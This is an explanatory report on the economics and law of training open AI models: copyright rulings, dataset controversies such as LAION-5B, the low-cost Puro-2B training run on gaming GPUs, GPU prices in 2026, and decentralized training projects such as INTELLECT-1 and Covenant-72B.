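Two federal judges in California ruled on the use of books to train AI models within days of each other in June 2025. William Alsup held that training Anthropic's Claude on books was fair use, but that downloading millions of them from pirate sites was not. He also accepted Anthropic's scanning of printed books it had bought. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but only because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence of harm to their sales. He wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would be unlawful in many cases.

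Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and a judge approved the agreement in July 2026. It covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, according to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The settlement compensates for how Anthropic got the books and leaves in place Alsup's view that training on them was lawful.

The first US appeals ruling on AI training, by contrast, went against the developer. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had used thousands of summaries from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, to train a search engine for court opinions. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, rejected Ross's fair use defence. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) notes that Ross's product did not generate text. The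 court called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. Ross was also building a direct competitor to Westlaw, which weakens the comparison with a general chatbot.

Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the decision for protecting the summaries at all. Copyright doesn't cover an idea that people can express in only a few ways, and a one-sentence summary of a legal rule may be close to that. The ruling doesn't bind courts in California or New York, where many of the cases against large AI companies are. Harfield's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (2026) reports that rights holders filed eight new AI copyright suits that month.

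The European Union relies more on disclosure. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and to follow a copyright policy that respects machine-readable opt-outs. In the official template, companies must name large public datasets and list the top 10% of scraped domains by volume, though small companies can list fewer domains. Developers of open models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork but not from these two duties. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market in August 2025 into compliance.

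### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

LAION-5B shows what can go wrong when nobody looks at the data. LAION, a German non-profit, released it in 2022 as a list of 5.85 billion image links with captions, extracted from Common Crawl. LAION used an OpenAI model to score how well each caption matched its picture, and kept the better matches. ImageNet's builders had paid people to check 14 million pictures, but LAION's dataset was so large that only software could check it. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a popular free image generator, trained it on part of the list.

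In December 2023 researchers at Stanford reported that the dataset contained more than 3,000 links to suspected images of child sexual abuse, and LAION withdrew it. LAION then worked with child-protection organisations to check its list against their digital fingerprints of known abuse images. In August 2024 it reissued the dataset as Re-LAION-5B, with 2,236 suspect links removed and about 5.5 billion pairs remaining. LAION also published the information needed to clean copies of the old list, but it could not make the holders do so.

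A photographer sued LAION for copying one of his pictures while building its dataset. Courts in Hamburg sided with LAION in 2024 and again on appeal, partly because European law allows copying for scientific research. A company that trains a commercial model can't rely on that exception.

### Do restrictions hurt newcomers more?

Restrictions mainly take away new text. Old crawls stay free, so a newcomer can still download the same 2019 web pages that Google used. Unknown developers may have an advantage if they run their own crawlers, because websites tend to block the ones they recognise. In the 2024 audit, Cohere could reach far more of the web's best text than OpenAI.

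But most newcomers depend on Common Crawl instead of running their own crawler, and websites block it more often than Google's or Meta's crawlers. Google can also reach almost everything through its search crawler, since few sites will risk disappearing from its results, although using those pages for training is a separate question. Longpre and colleagues call academic and non-commercial users "secondary victims" of a conflict between publishers and large companies.

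A large company can also pay for data. In 2024 Google reportedly agreed to give Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its posts, more than twenty times what Ai2 spent on compute for the first version of Olmo 3. In *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026) object to exclusive deals in particular, because they stop others from using data that would otherwise have been available. Macpherson and Tumadóttir run programmes at Public Knowledge and Creative Commons, which campaign for open access, so they have a stake in the issue.

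Legal costs are also harder for smaller organizations to bear. Ross shut down its service in 2021 because it could not afford the lawsuit, more than three years before any court ruled that it had infringed. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement was equal to about two weeks of its spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, but nearly ten times the five-year award that Ai2 received from Nvidia and the US government. Buying books is much cheaper than settling over pirated ones. At an assumed $10 each, 482,000 second-hand copies would cost under $5 million before scanning, though that is still more than most university groups can spend.

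The best direct test suggests that obeying opt-outs does little harm to a model's general ability. In a 2025 study by Swiss researchers, models with 1.5 billion parameters learned general knowledge about equally well with and without pages from sites that had opted out. Common Crawl cites this result in its own defence. However, the researchers also found that removing the major scientific publishers made models worse at biomedicine. The general-knowledge result may also not hold for large models, which could have remembered more of what was in the excluded pages.

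AI-written text may add to the advantage of holding old data. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite an estimate that AI had produced about 30% of the text and images on the internet by 2025. Models that train repeatedly on such output can lose rare words, facts and viewpoints. Jarvis and colleagues argue that this hurts speakers of less common languages most, because they have little human text to start with and can't easily pay for more. In one theoretical model they use, a developer needs ten times as much data to reach the same low error when a tenth of the data is synthetic. Developers filter real datasets and mix old text with new, so the practical effect is probably smaller.

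Restrictions therefore don't stop a newcomer from training a competent general model. They matter more for recent news, specialist knowledge and anything else publishers can sell, where companies with money have a clear lead.

### Models trained only on openly licensed text

The Common Pile, which EleutherAI and its partners released in June 2025, was meant to avoid these disputes. Its 30 sources include research papers, old books, government documents, code and transcripts of speech. Much of the work was checking licences, because people often post other people's work under open licences they had no right to grant.

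To test the collection, the team trained two seven-billion-parameter models called Comma, on one trillion and two trillion tokens respectively. The shorter run took about 4.2×10²² operations, which would cost about $90,000 on H100s at $3 per GPU-hour.

Comma scored about 42% on MMLU, against 35% for the first Llama model of the same size, which Meta trained on a trillion tokens of mostly unlicensed text in 2023. Comma was also better at programming, but it scored about 63% against Llama's 76% on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible ending to an everyday scene. These results are consistent with Comma's training data, which contains a lot of papers and code but few of the blogs, forums and stories where people describe ordinary life.

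In 2025, Comma matched a model from 2023 but was far behind Alibaba's eight-billion-parameter Qwen 3, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens. At roughly four bytes per token, the Common Pile's eight terabytes come to about two trillion tokens before filtering, an eighth of FineWeb. Training on the best parts more than once helps only up to a point. Openly licensed text is enough to train a useful small model, but nobody has shown that it is enough for a large one.

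### Data that was never public

Web text is mainly useful for pretraining. For post-training, leading developers commission material that has never been online. They pay doctors, lawyers, programmers and scientists to write difficult tasks, model answers and marking schemes. They also buy practice environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model carries out tasks and a program scores the results. An environment for office work might contain a fake company's email and spreadsheets, a request from a manager and a script that checks whether the model updated the right figures.

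Companies that spend billions of dollars on such data have little reason to share it. The data also goes out of date as models improve. In trial-and-error training, a model attempts a task several times and learns from the difference between good and bad attempts, so it learns nothing when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. A better model therefore needs harder tasks, and last year's environments lose much of their value.

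Some of this material is becoming public. In 2025 researchers at Stanford, Princeton and elsewhere published SWE-smith, a method for making programming tasks automatically. It takes a working program from the code-sharing site GitHub, inserts a bug that makes some of the program's own tests fail, and asks a model to fix it. The tests check the fix, so no expert has to. The researchers made 50,000 tasks from 128 projects. Ai2 published the post-training data for Olmo 3, and the company Prime Intellect runs an online hub where people share environments.

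Programming suits this approach because tests come with the code. Medicine, law and management have no equivalent, so someone with experience must decide what counts as a good answer. OpenAI's GDPval, a test of work from 44 occupations, shows how much effort that takes. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks. OpenAI released 220 of them, which is useful for measuring models but very little to train on. Developers without expert data often train on the answers of stronger models instead, a form of distillation that those models' owners may forbid.

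### Biological data withheld for safety

A few developers leave data out because a model that learned from it could be dangerous. The Arc Institute, a non-profit in California, and its partners built Evo 2, a model that learns from DNA the way a language model learns from text. They released its weights, code and training data in February 2025. The larger version has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters from all kinds of living things. Training it took about 2.2×10²⁴ operations, seven times as many as GPT-3.

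Evo 2's training data excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals and plants. Its developers kept viruses that infect only bacteria. As they intended, the model predicted the excluded kind of sequence poorly in their tests, and it did no better than chance at judging how mutations affect proteins from human viruses. Excluding data makes casual misuse harder, but it is a weak safeguard for an open-weight model because later users can train the model further on the excluded data.

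Other scientists want to control access to the data. In February 2026 a group writing in the journal *Science* proposed sorting biological data into five tiers, modelled on the safety levels of laboratories that handle microbes. Nearly all data would stay open. For more sensitive data, such as measurements that link a virus's genes to how easily it spreads, researchers would have to prove their identity and explain why they need access. They could analyse the most dangerous data only on secure computers, without taking a copy away. The tiers would control data from future experiments better than data from past ones, because genome databases have been free to download for decades and nobody can recall the copies.

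## Puro-2B: a language model trained on gaming cards for $6,900

Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing trained Puro-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, from scratch in 2026. Like Krizhevsky in 2012, they used gaming cards, in their case Nvidia's fastest, the RTX 5090. They estimate that the final training run cost about $6,900. Most of the text came from free web, maths and code datasets, and the training program builds on Nvidia's free Megatron software. The team has released the model's weights, code and data.

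### The run and its price

*Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes two phases of training. The first used mostly general English text, and the second added more maths and code.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 cards | 24 | 96 | |
| Tokens | 439 billion | 960 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Days | 10.4 | 7.2 | 17.6 |
| Card-hours | 6,009 | 16,505 | 22,514 |
| Cost at $0.31 a card-hour | $1,840 | $5,050 | $6,890 |

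The compute formula gives 6 × 2×10⁹ × 1.4×10¹², or 1.68×10²² operations, about a nineteenth of GPT-3's total. According to the team's logs, each card typically sustained 238 trillion operations a second in the first phase and 192 trillion in the second, which comes to a similar total of 1.66×10²² over the recorded hours. The hours are therefore believable, and the main uncertainty in the price is the hourly rate.

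Luo and colleagues calculated that rate themselves. They spread the cost of their hardware and electricity over five years and got 12,000 yuan ($1,763) a month for a server with eight cards, or 31 cents per card-hour. This assumes that the cards are in use for every hour of those five years. If the lab replaced them after three years, the run would cost up to $11,500. The second phase needed 12 servers, which at this rate cost almost $1.3 million over five years. Yanfu Investments, a Chinese investment firm, supplied GPUs and made this larger phase possible. EleutherAI's models also depended on a sponsor's hardware.

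### What the price leaves out

The $6,900 covers one successful run of a finished recipe. It excludes collecting and cleaning the data, trial runs, failed runs, post-training, testing, storage, networking and salaries. Luo and colleagues state these exclusions and describe the figure as the cost of repeating the run, not of developing the model.

The $6,900 leaves out the cost of experiments and salaries. To learn how the model's score depends on spending, the Puro-2B team trained five versions of the second phase on randomly shuffled text, using from 60 billion to 961 billion tokens. Together these runs used 1.86 trillion tokens, which would cost about $9,800 at the same rate. The team also trained 15 smaller models to compare optimizers and number formats. To choose the data, they trained a small Qwen model a little further on samples from each candidate dataset and compared the test scores.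 The paper has 11 authors, and a month's pay for all of them would almost certainly come to more than $6,900.

A second lab can skip most of this work because the recipe is public. If it has the cards, $6,900 is a fair estimate of its computing bill.

### How Puro-2B compares with other small models

Luo and colleagues ran Puro-2B and its competitors, all before post-training, on the same 15 tests of maths, programming, knowledge and reasoning. They also estimated the cost of training each model at 2026 prices.

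| Model | Average score | Estimated cost of training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (Google) | 48.6 | $41,000 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (Meta) | 52.2 | $1.5 million |
| Qwen2 1.5B (Alibaba) | 55.1 | $84,000 |
| Puro-2B, shorter run | 55.5 | $4,400 |
| Puro-2B | 57.8 | $6,900 |
| YuLan-Mini 2.4B | 58.8 | $48,000 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B (Alibaba) | 60.7 | $217,000 |
| Falcon-H1-Deep 1.5B | 63.5 | $36,000 |
| Qwen3 1.7B (Alibaba) | 65.3 | $479,000 |
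| SmolLM3 3B (Hugging Face) | 65.9 | $719,000 |

Puro-2B beats Qwen2 1.5B on 13 of the 15 tests and Qwen2.5 1.5B on only two. Alibaba released both in 2024, so a university team has roughly matched a large company's small models two years later. Puro-2B solves 60% of the primary-school maths problems in GSM8K and 31% of the programming tasks in HumanEval. These scores are far higher than those of Karpathy's $73 model but lower than those of Qwen3 1.7B, a model of similar size from 2025, which solves 76% and 51%.

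The estimates in the cost column were made using different methods. Where a developer had published its GPU-hours, Luo and colleagues priced those. For Qwen, Gemma and Falcon, they used the compute formula and assumed H100s running at 70% of their peak speed, which real jobs seldom reach. SmolLM3's reported hours give $719,000, but the formula would have given only about $260,000. Alibaba's real costs for Qwen were therefore probably higher than the table suggests.

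A second inconsistency favours Puro-2B. The team priced its own cards at the cost of owning them and everyone else's at the cost of renting them. By the method the team used for Qwen, with H100s at $3.25 an hour, Puro-2B would have cost about $21,900. That is still only a quarter of the figure for Qwen2 1.5B, but it is just 40% less than the figure for Falcon-H1-Deep, which scores almost six points higher.

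Puro-2B's scores may be inflated, because Luo and colleagues did not check all their training text for questions from the tests. They also used text written by other models, so part of Puro-2B's ability came through distillation, as with Olmo 3.

### Where the savings came from

The shorter Puro-2B run used about a sixth as many operations as Qwen2 1.5B, and each operation cost about 30% as much. Cheap cards and eight-bit arithmetic made each operation cheaper, while the optimizer (the rule for updating weights) and data handling reduced the number needed.

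| Change | Compared with | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 cards | Rented H200s, at peak speed | 2.7× |
| Eight-bit arithmetic | 16-bit arithmetic | 1.34× |
| MuonH optimizer | Muon | 1.19× |
| Text ordered by quality | Shuffled text | 1.65× |
| Ordered text plus averaged checkpoints | Shuffled text | 2.40× |

The savings multiply to a factor of about ten if the last row represents both data methods. Luo and colleagues treat such a product as illustrative only, because they measured each saving against a different baseline.

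An accelerator can multiply eight-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. But eight bits can represent only 256 values, and one unusually large number in a matrix would leave only a few coarse steps for all the others. The team therefore used a method from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which splits the numbers into small blocks and gives each block its own scale. It kept more delicate calculations at higher precision. Since only 72% of the arithmetic used eight bits, the run could be at most 1.56 times as fast, and a test on a slightly smaller model ran 1.36 times as fast. The lower precision also made the models very slightly worse, and about 2% more training would make up for that, leaving a net speedup of 1.34 times.

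MuonH is a variant of Muon, the update rule from the NanoGPT speedrun. Under ordinary Muon, a weight matrix can grow or shrink during training, so a step of fixed length may change it by a large proportion early on and a small one later. MuonH keeps the size of each matrix, *R*, at its starting value, where *R* is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If *W* is the matrix, *u* the proposed change scaled to size 1, and *η* the learning rate, each step is

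W → W − ηRu, then rescale W to size R

With *η* at 0.01, every step changes the matrix by 1% of its size, so the team can plan the relative change directly. In a trial with a 170-million-parameter model, MuonH ended with a loss of 3.029 and ordinary Muon with 3.073. When the team adjusted ordinary Muon's steps to the same proportions, its loss was 3.030. The schedule of step sizes therefore seems to explain nearly all of MuonH's benefit.

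The estimates of how much MuonH and eight-bit arithmetic save both come from models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Puro-2B was trained on 700, and nobody has checked whether the same savings hold at that ratio.

To order the text, the team used quality ratings that came with many of the datasets. It sorted each rated dataset from worst to best and cut every dataset into 376 slices. It then trained on the first slice of each dataset, then the second, and so on, so the quality rose while the mix of subjects stayed roughly constant. This ordering raised the average score from 56.0 to 57.2.

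Developers commonly make the training steps tiny towards the end so that the model settles. Because the best text comes last in this ordering, the model would learn least from it. The team therefore returned to a checkpoint from shortly before the end and trained on the last 29 billion tokens with a constant learning rate. This kept the steps larger, which leaves the weights jittering around a good solution, so the team averaged the weights of six checkpoints to smooth out the jitter. The score rose to 57.8.

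To convert these points into dollars, Luo and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores of the five shuffled runs. On that curve, reaching 57.8 with shuffled text would cost $16,550, or 2.4 times the cost of Puro-2B. This is the least reliable number in the table. Doubling the spending on the second phase adds only about one point on the curve, so a small difference in score becomes a large difference in cost. The estimate is also extrapolated well beyond the most expensive shuffled run, which cost $6,900. The team also restarted from two different checkpoints and kept the better result. The other scored 56.8, which is worse than ordered text without averaging.

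The evidence that the two data methods together help somewhat is stronger. After identical post-training on maths and code, the model with ordered text and averaged checkpoints solved an average of 76.1% of GSM8K problems over three repeats, compared with 74.1% for the shuffled one. If this advantage had come only from leaked test questions, or from seeing good text last, it would probably have faded during post-training.

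### Are gaming cards really cheaper?

Luo and colleagues compared four Nvidia cards in August 2026. The last two columns give the peak number of operations a dollar buys, in units of 10¹⁸. The RTX PRO 6000 is a workstation card from the same generation as the RTX 5090.

| Card | Memory | Link between cards | Power | Price per hour | 16-bit operations per dollar | Eight-bit operations per dollar |
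|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 80 GB | 600 GB/s | 400 W | $1.79 | 0.63 | none |
| H200 | 141 GB | 900 GB/s | 700 W | $4.00 | 0.89 | 1.78 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 96 GB | 128 GB/s | 600 W | $1.89 | 0.96 | 1.92 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 128 GB/s | 575 W | $0.31 | 2.43 | 4.87 |

The RTX 5090 appears to be 2.7 times as good value as the H200, though the first three prices are rents, which include a cloud company's profit and idle hours, while the fourth is a cost of ownership.

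Pricing a data-centre chip in the same way changes the result, giving the H100 a higher peak per dollar than the RTX 5090. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) lists the H100's purchase price in July as $25,000 to $35,000. In *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, Matsuoka (2026) adds 50% to the price of a chip for the rest of the system. With that addition, a $30,000 H100 costs about $1.10 an hour over five years, including electricity at eight cents a kilowatt-hour. Its peak is 3.2×10¹⁸ 16-bit operations per dollar, a third more than the RTX 5090's. The two are probably closer in practice, since training jobs often run H100s at half their peak or less, while the Tsinghua team got 73% of the possible speed from its cards in the first phase.

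So most of the saving attributed to gaming cards comes from owning hardware and keeping it in use. Gaming cards still help a poor lab by letting it start with less money. At these prices, eight H100s and their server cost about $360,000, while the Tsinghua team's eight-card server costs at most $106,000, including five years of electricity. The team also had less choice than an American lab, because policy and cost kept it from getting Nvidia's newest data-centre chips. The RTX 5090 itself, however, exceeded the US speed limit for chips sold to China when it came out in 2025.

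### Why gaming cards don't replace data-centre chips

Puro-2B is about as large a model as RTX 5090s can comfortably train. Training takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a two-billion-parameter model needs 32 gigabytes, the card's entire memory, before any intermediate results are stored. The team had to spread each copy of the model over two cards in the first phase and four in the second. A 70-billion-parameter model like Apertus would need 35 of these cards, or eight H200s, just to hold its weights and the other values stored for each weight during training.

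The shortage of memory also influenced the model's size. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a model with about 12 billion parameters, but that model would need around 190 gigabytes of memory to train and cost its users more to run. A smaller model trained on more tokens fits the cards better, though Luo and colleagues don't present it as the best use of the compute.

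Slow connections are the other main problem. Data-centre chips like the H200 have a special link that carries up to 900 gigabytes a second, while the RTX 5090 relies on the server's ordinary slots, which carry at most 128. That is too slow for splitting the matrices inside each layer, as Megatron-LM does. The team instead put different layers on different cards, so data moved only between one group of layers and the next. Still, each card worked a fifth more slowly when the team went from 24 cards to 96, because combining results took up more of the time. Staying with 24 cards would have saved about $1,000 but taken 34 days instead of 18.

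At peak speed, an RTX 5090 gaming card uses almost four times as much energy per operation as an H200 data-centre card. This may not matter to a university, but a company with a fixed power supply for its data centre would get far less computing done with gaming cards.

Nvidia adds some limits of its own. The card's matrix circuits run at half speed when they add up results at the precision that training normally requires. Nvidia's driver, the software that controls the card, also stops gaming cards from sending data directly to one another, so the data has to pass through the server's main memory. It restricts data arriving over the network in a similar way. The Tsinghua team changed the software to remove both communication restrictions, which roughly doubled the speed at which its cards could combine results. Nvidia doesn't support such changes, and the team withheld some details because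 of the licence. The recipe also works with the standard driver, but more slowly.

In 2017 Nvidia added a ban on most data-centre use to the licence for its gaming drivers, which affects who can offer the cards to others. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, still counts the RTX 5090 among the cards that cloud providers rent out, and GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* shows offers from 14 cents an hour. Luo and colleagues therefore overstate the licence's effect when they write that it leaves the RTX 5090 with no widely available public rental channel. However, the cheapest offers on such sites are a poor guide to the usual price. GPUTable also shows an H100 for 16 cents an hour, when completed rentals averaged $2.74 in October. A single cheap card is also very different from the 96 cards on a fast shared network that the second phase of Puro-2B used.

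### The memory shortage

At Epoch AI's rate of 49% a year, a dollar spent on chips would buy seven times as much computing after five years. A shortage of memory chips could now slow that improvement.

Every accelerator needs fast memory beside its processor, and three companies make most of the world's supply. They have moved most of their production towards the high-bandwidth memory in AI accelerators and memory for servers. Matsuoka reports that contract prices for conventional memory rose by about 90% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and kept rising in the second quarter. Memory now makes up 40% to 50% of the cost of an accelerator's parts. New factories will add little supply before 2027 or 2028, and the head of SK hynix, one of the three suppliers, has warned that the shortage could last until 2030.

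In a scenario for the largest training runs, Matsuoka assumes that computing per dollar will improve by 25% a year, or by 10% if the shortage persists. After five years, a dollar would buy three times as much computing at the higher rate and 1.6 times as much at the lower. Even the higher rate is well below Epoch's trend. If these assumptions are right, developers who wait for hardware to get cheaper will wait much longer than they did in the past. Better algorithms and data, which provided most of the recent savings on GPT-2, would have to provide an even larger share of future savings.

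The shortage also favours those who bought chips early. Moving data through memory is the main cost of running a language model. In Matsuoka's model, an owner whose H100s have already paid for themselves can do this for less than a third of what a buyer of new chips pays in 2026. The shortage affects gaming cards too, because their memory comes from the same three companies.

### Rental prices in 2026

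A small developer can avoid the purchase price of GPUs by renting them, but rents rose for most of 2026. SemiAnalysis describes a "run on GPUs" early in the year and attributes it to demand for Anthropic's models, growing use of open models and newly funded AI companies looking for chips.

List prices were still climbing in the autumn. According to IntuitionLabs, the price of an H100 reserved in advance from Amazon rose from $5.19 an hour in August to $5.97 in October, and the price at the cloud company Runpod rose from $3.29 to $3.99. Another provider, Nebius, raised its rates for four types of Nvidia processor by 17% to 21% on 1 October (Scott, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*, 2026). Training a model like Puro-2B on rented H100s at $3 an hour would cost about $35,000. A 20% rise would add $7,000, about as much as the Tsinghua team's whole estimate.

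Older chips did not all follow. Sarı groups cards by age and gives the median advertised price for each group.

| Cards | October 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Newest, from 2024 on | $2.12 | $5.45 |
| From 2020 to 2023, including the H100 and A100 | $1.35 | $1.60 |
| Older | $1.77 | $1.06 |

The first row exaggerates the increase for any one card because listings change from month to month and expensive new models such as the B300 have joined the group since 2024. The figure in the second row matters more for a small developer, and it rose by less than a fifth in two years.

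In November, rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell by 30% to 40% within weeks, according to the news service Cailian Press (财联社), in *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%* (2026), which cites The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. One reason was a new US export order, which left a temporary surplus of chips in the American market. Higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centres had also reduced demand. Brokers told The Information, for *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, that some start-ups were quietly trying to pass on capacity they had rented.

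Hourly rents fell less, with the rate for a B200, a recent data-centre chip, dropping 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. SpaceX cut its rate for small clusters of chips from the same generation from about $15 an hour per GPU to between $10 and $12. Elon Musk confirmed the cut but said prices for the large clusters used to train big models were still rising. If that continues, developers who need a hundred chips will benefit from the surplus before those who need ten thousand.

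## INTELLECT-1 and its successors: training over the internet

INTELLECT-1 is a language model with 10 billion parameters that the company Prime Intellect trained in late 2024 on servers in North America, Europe and Asia, linked by the internet. Thirty companies and individuals lent the processors. In the earlier cases, the machines were close together, and even the 96 gaming cards used to train Puro-2B shared a fast local network. Pooling processors over ordinary internet connections works, and it could let scattered owners train a large model without a sponsor. The largest such run used more compute than GPT-3's training, but these projects remain far from the frontier, mainly because they have too few chips.

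### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In data parallelism, each machine holds a full copy of the model, and the machines average their corrections after every step. For a model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes each, the corrections take up 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits. A line that carries one gigabit a second takes 160 seconds to send them. If the chips take 10 seconds to calculate a step, they sit idle for 160 of every 170 seconds, or about 94% of the time. The fastest data-centre networks carry 3.2 terabits a second, so the same transfer takes a twentieth of a second there.

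A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, much slower than one gigabit. At that speed, the usual method would take 5,000 years to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

With ordinary training software, one lost machine also stops the whole job, as Meta's engineers found when training OPT-175B. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agora* that volunteers may leave every few minutes, so a public run on this software would make little progress between restarts.

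### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets each site train alone for many steps and share only the net result. One round works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data, without contacting the others.
3. After a set number of steps, each site compares its weights with the ones it started from. The difference is its net change.
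4. The sites exchange their net changes and average them.
5. They apply the average to the starting copy, usually with some of the movement from earlier rounds added, and begin the next round from the result.

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00, and training changes it to 0.90 at one site and 0.94 at another. The average change is −0.08. If the sites add nothing from earlier rounds, both restart from 0.92.

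On the one-gigabit line in the example, sites that share every 500 steps work for 5,000 seconds, then spend 160 seconds on the transfer. The share of time spent idle falls from 94% to about 3%. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) found that eight workers training this way did as well as workers that synchronised at every step, while communicating 500 times less.

The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and the average of several good solutions can be worse than any one of them. The effect grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI calculates from the experiments in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the compute. If the trend continued to 10,000 sites, far more than anyone has tested, training would need six times as much compute as on a single cluster.

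### Sending smaller updates

Sites can also compress what they send. Prime Intellect rounded each number in INTELLECT-1's updates from 32 bits to eight, which cut their size fourfold. Combined with sharing updates only every 100 steps, this reduced total traffic 400-fold.

Covenant-72B, a larger model from 2026, used much stronger compression. Its software divides each matrix into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change takes two bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block needs 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Each site keeps a record of what it left out and adds most of it to the next update, so a small change that keeps recurring eventually grows large enough to be sent.

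The loss in quality seems small. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that it is equivalent to losing about 1% of the training compute, based on Covenant-72B's results. This estimate is rough because Covenant-72B's developers compared it with other people's models and did not train an uncompressed version of the same size.

### INTELLECT-1's 42 days

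Prime Intellect began training INTELLECT-1 on 10 October 2024 with four servers and eventually had 14 running at once. Each contained eight H100s, so participants needed data-centre hardware. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes training the model on a trillion tokens, more than half of them from FineWeb-Edu. The training took about 6×10²² operations, a fifth of GPT-3's total and roughly as many as EleutherAI used for GPT-NeoX-20B.

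Each server took 38 minutes to run its 100 steps. The exchange that followed took a median of 103 seconds when all the servers were in the United States, and 469 seconds when they were on three continents. The chips were therefore busy 96% of the time in the United States setup and 83% of the time in the three-continent one. Connections sometimes slowed down for no apparent reason, so a program kept measuring them and changed the order in which servers passed data.

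Servers joining and leaving caused more trouble than the average speed of the links. Whenever a new server joined, the others stopped for 30 to 60 minutes while it copied the model. When four of twelve servers dropped out at once, the team had to go back to a saved copy of the model.

INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5% on MMLU. Meta's first Llama models, which also trained on about a trillion tokens, scored 35.1% with seven billion parameters and 46.9% with 13 billion. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, INTELLECT-1 scored 72% and the smaller Llama scored 78%. FineWeb-Edu's bias towards textbook subjects could explain much of this pattern. The scores show no sign of serious damage from training over the internet, but a moderate loss is still possible.

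### Covenant-72B and untrusted participants

Prime Intellect chose its contributors, but Covenant AI, a company that works with the blockchain network Bittensor, let anyone with suitable hardware join and rewarded them for useful work. In March 2026 it reported that it had trained a model with 72 billion parameters this way, on 1.1 trillion tokens. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, with an average of 17 in each round.

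An open run has to cope with people who send faulty updates or collect rewards without doing the work. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that tests a sample of the updates by measuring how much each one improves the model on a small amount of text. It also checks whether an update helps more on the text that the participant was supposed to use than on other text. If it doesn't, the program gives the participant a negative score, because they may have copied someone else's update. The software also scales down unusually large updates, so no single participant can dominate the average.

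Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, which kept the chips busy 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues say that each participant downloaded at less than 500 megabits a second. That is hard to reconcile with the 70 seconds, because downloading 19 compressed updates of about two gigabytes each at that speed would take ten minutes. The limit may have applied to each GPU instead of each participant, in which case the run needed much better connections than most homes have.

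| Test | Covenant-72B | K2 Diamond, 65B | Llama 2, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| Harder school science (ARC-Challenge) | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| Everyday common sense (HellaSwag) | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |

Covenant-72B roughly matched two models trained on ordinary clusters, although it was trained on less text. But its datasets were newer, and its last stage of training included instructions paired with answers, which tend to raise scores on exam-style tests. Llama 2 came out in July 2023, so Covenant-72B reached roughly the same level more than two and a half years after Meta.

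Other pooled runs have done worse. The company Nous Research trained its 40-billion-parameter Consilience model on 1.2 trillion tokens, using nearly as much compute as GPT-3 took. In Lidin and colleagues' tests, the model scored 24% on MMLU, no better than guessing.

### Splitting one model among gaming cards

Every participant in Covenant-72B had to hold the whole model in memory. This takes almost 1.2 terabytes at 16 bytes per parameter, so each participant needed at least a server with eight B200s. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, puts the rent for one at about $50 an hour and writes that "almost no one can join".

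Avraham and colleagues at Pluralis Research lowered the requirement by splitting their 8.6-billion-parameter model, Pluralis-8B, into seven groups of layers and giving each machine one group, much as the Tsinghua team did with its gaming cards. The intermediate results have to cross the internet for every batch of text, so Pluralis redesigned the layers to shrink these results about a hundredfold. If a machine goes offline, the software sends its work to another machine that holds the same layers.

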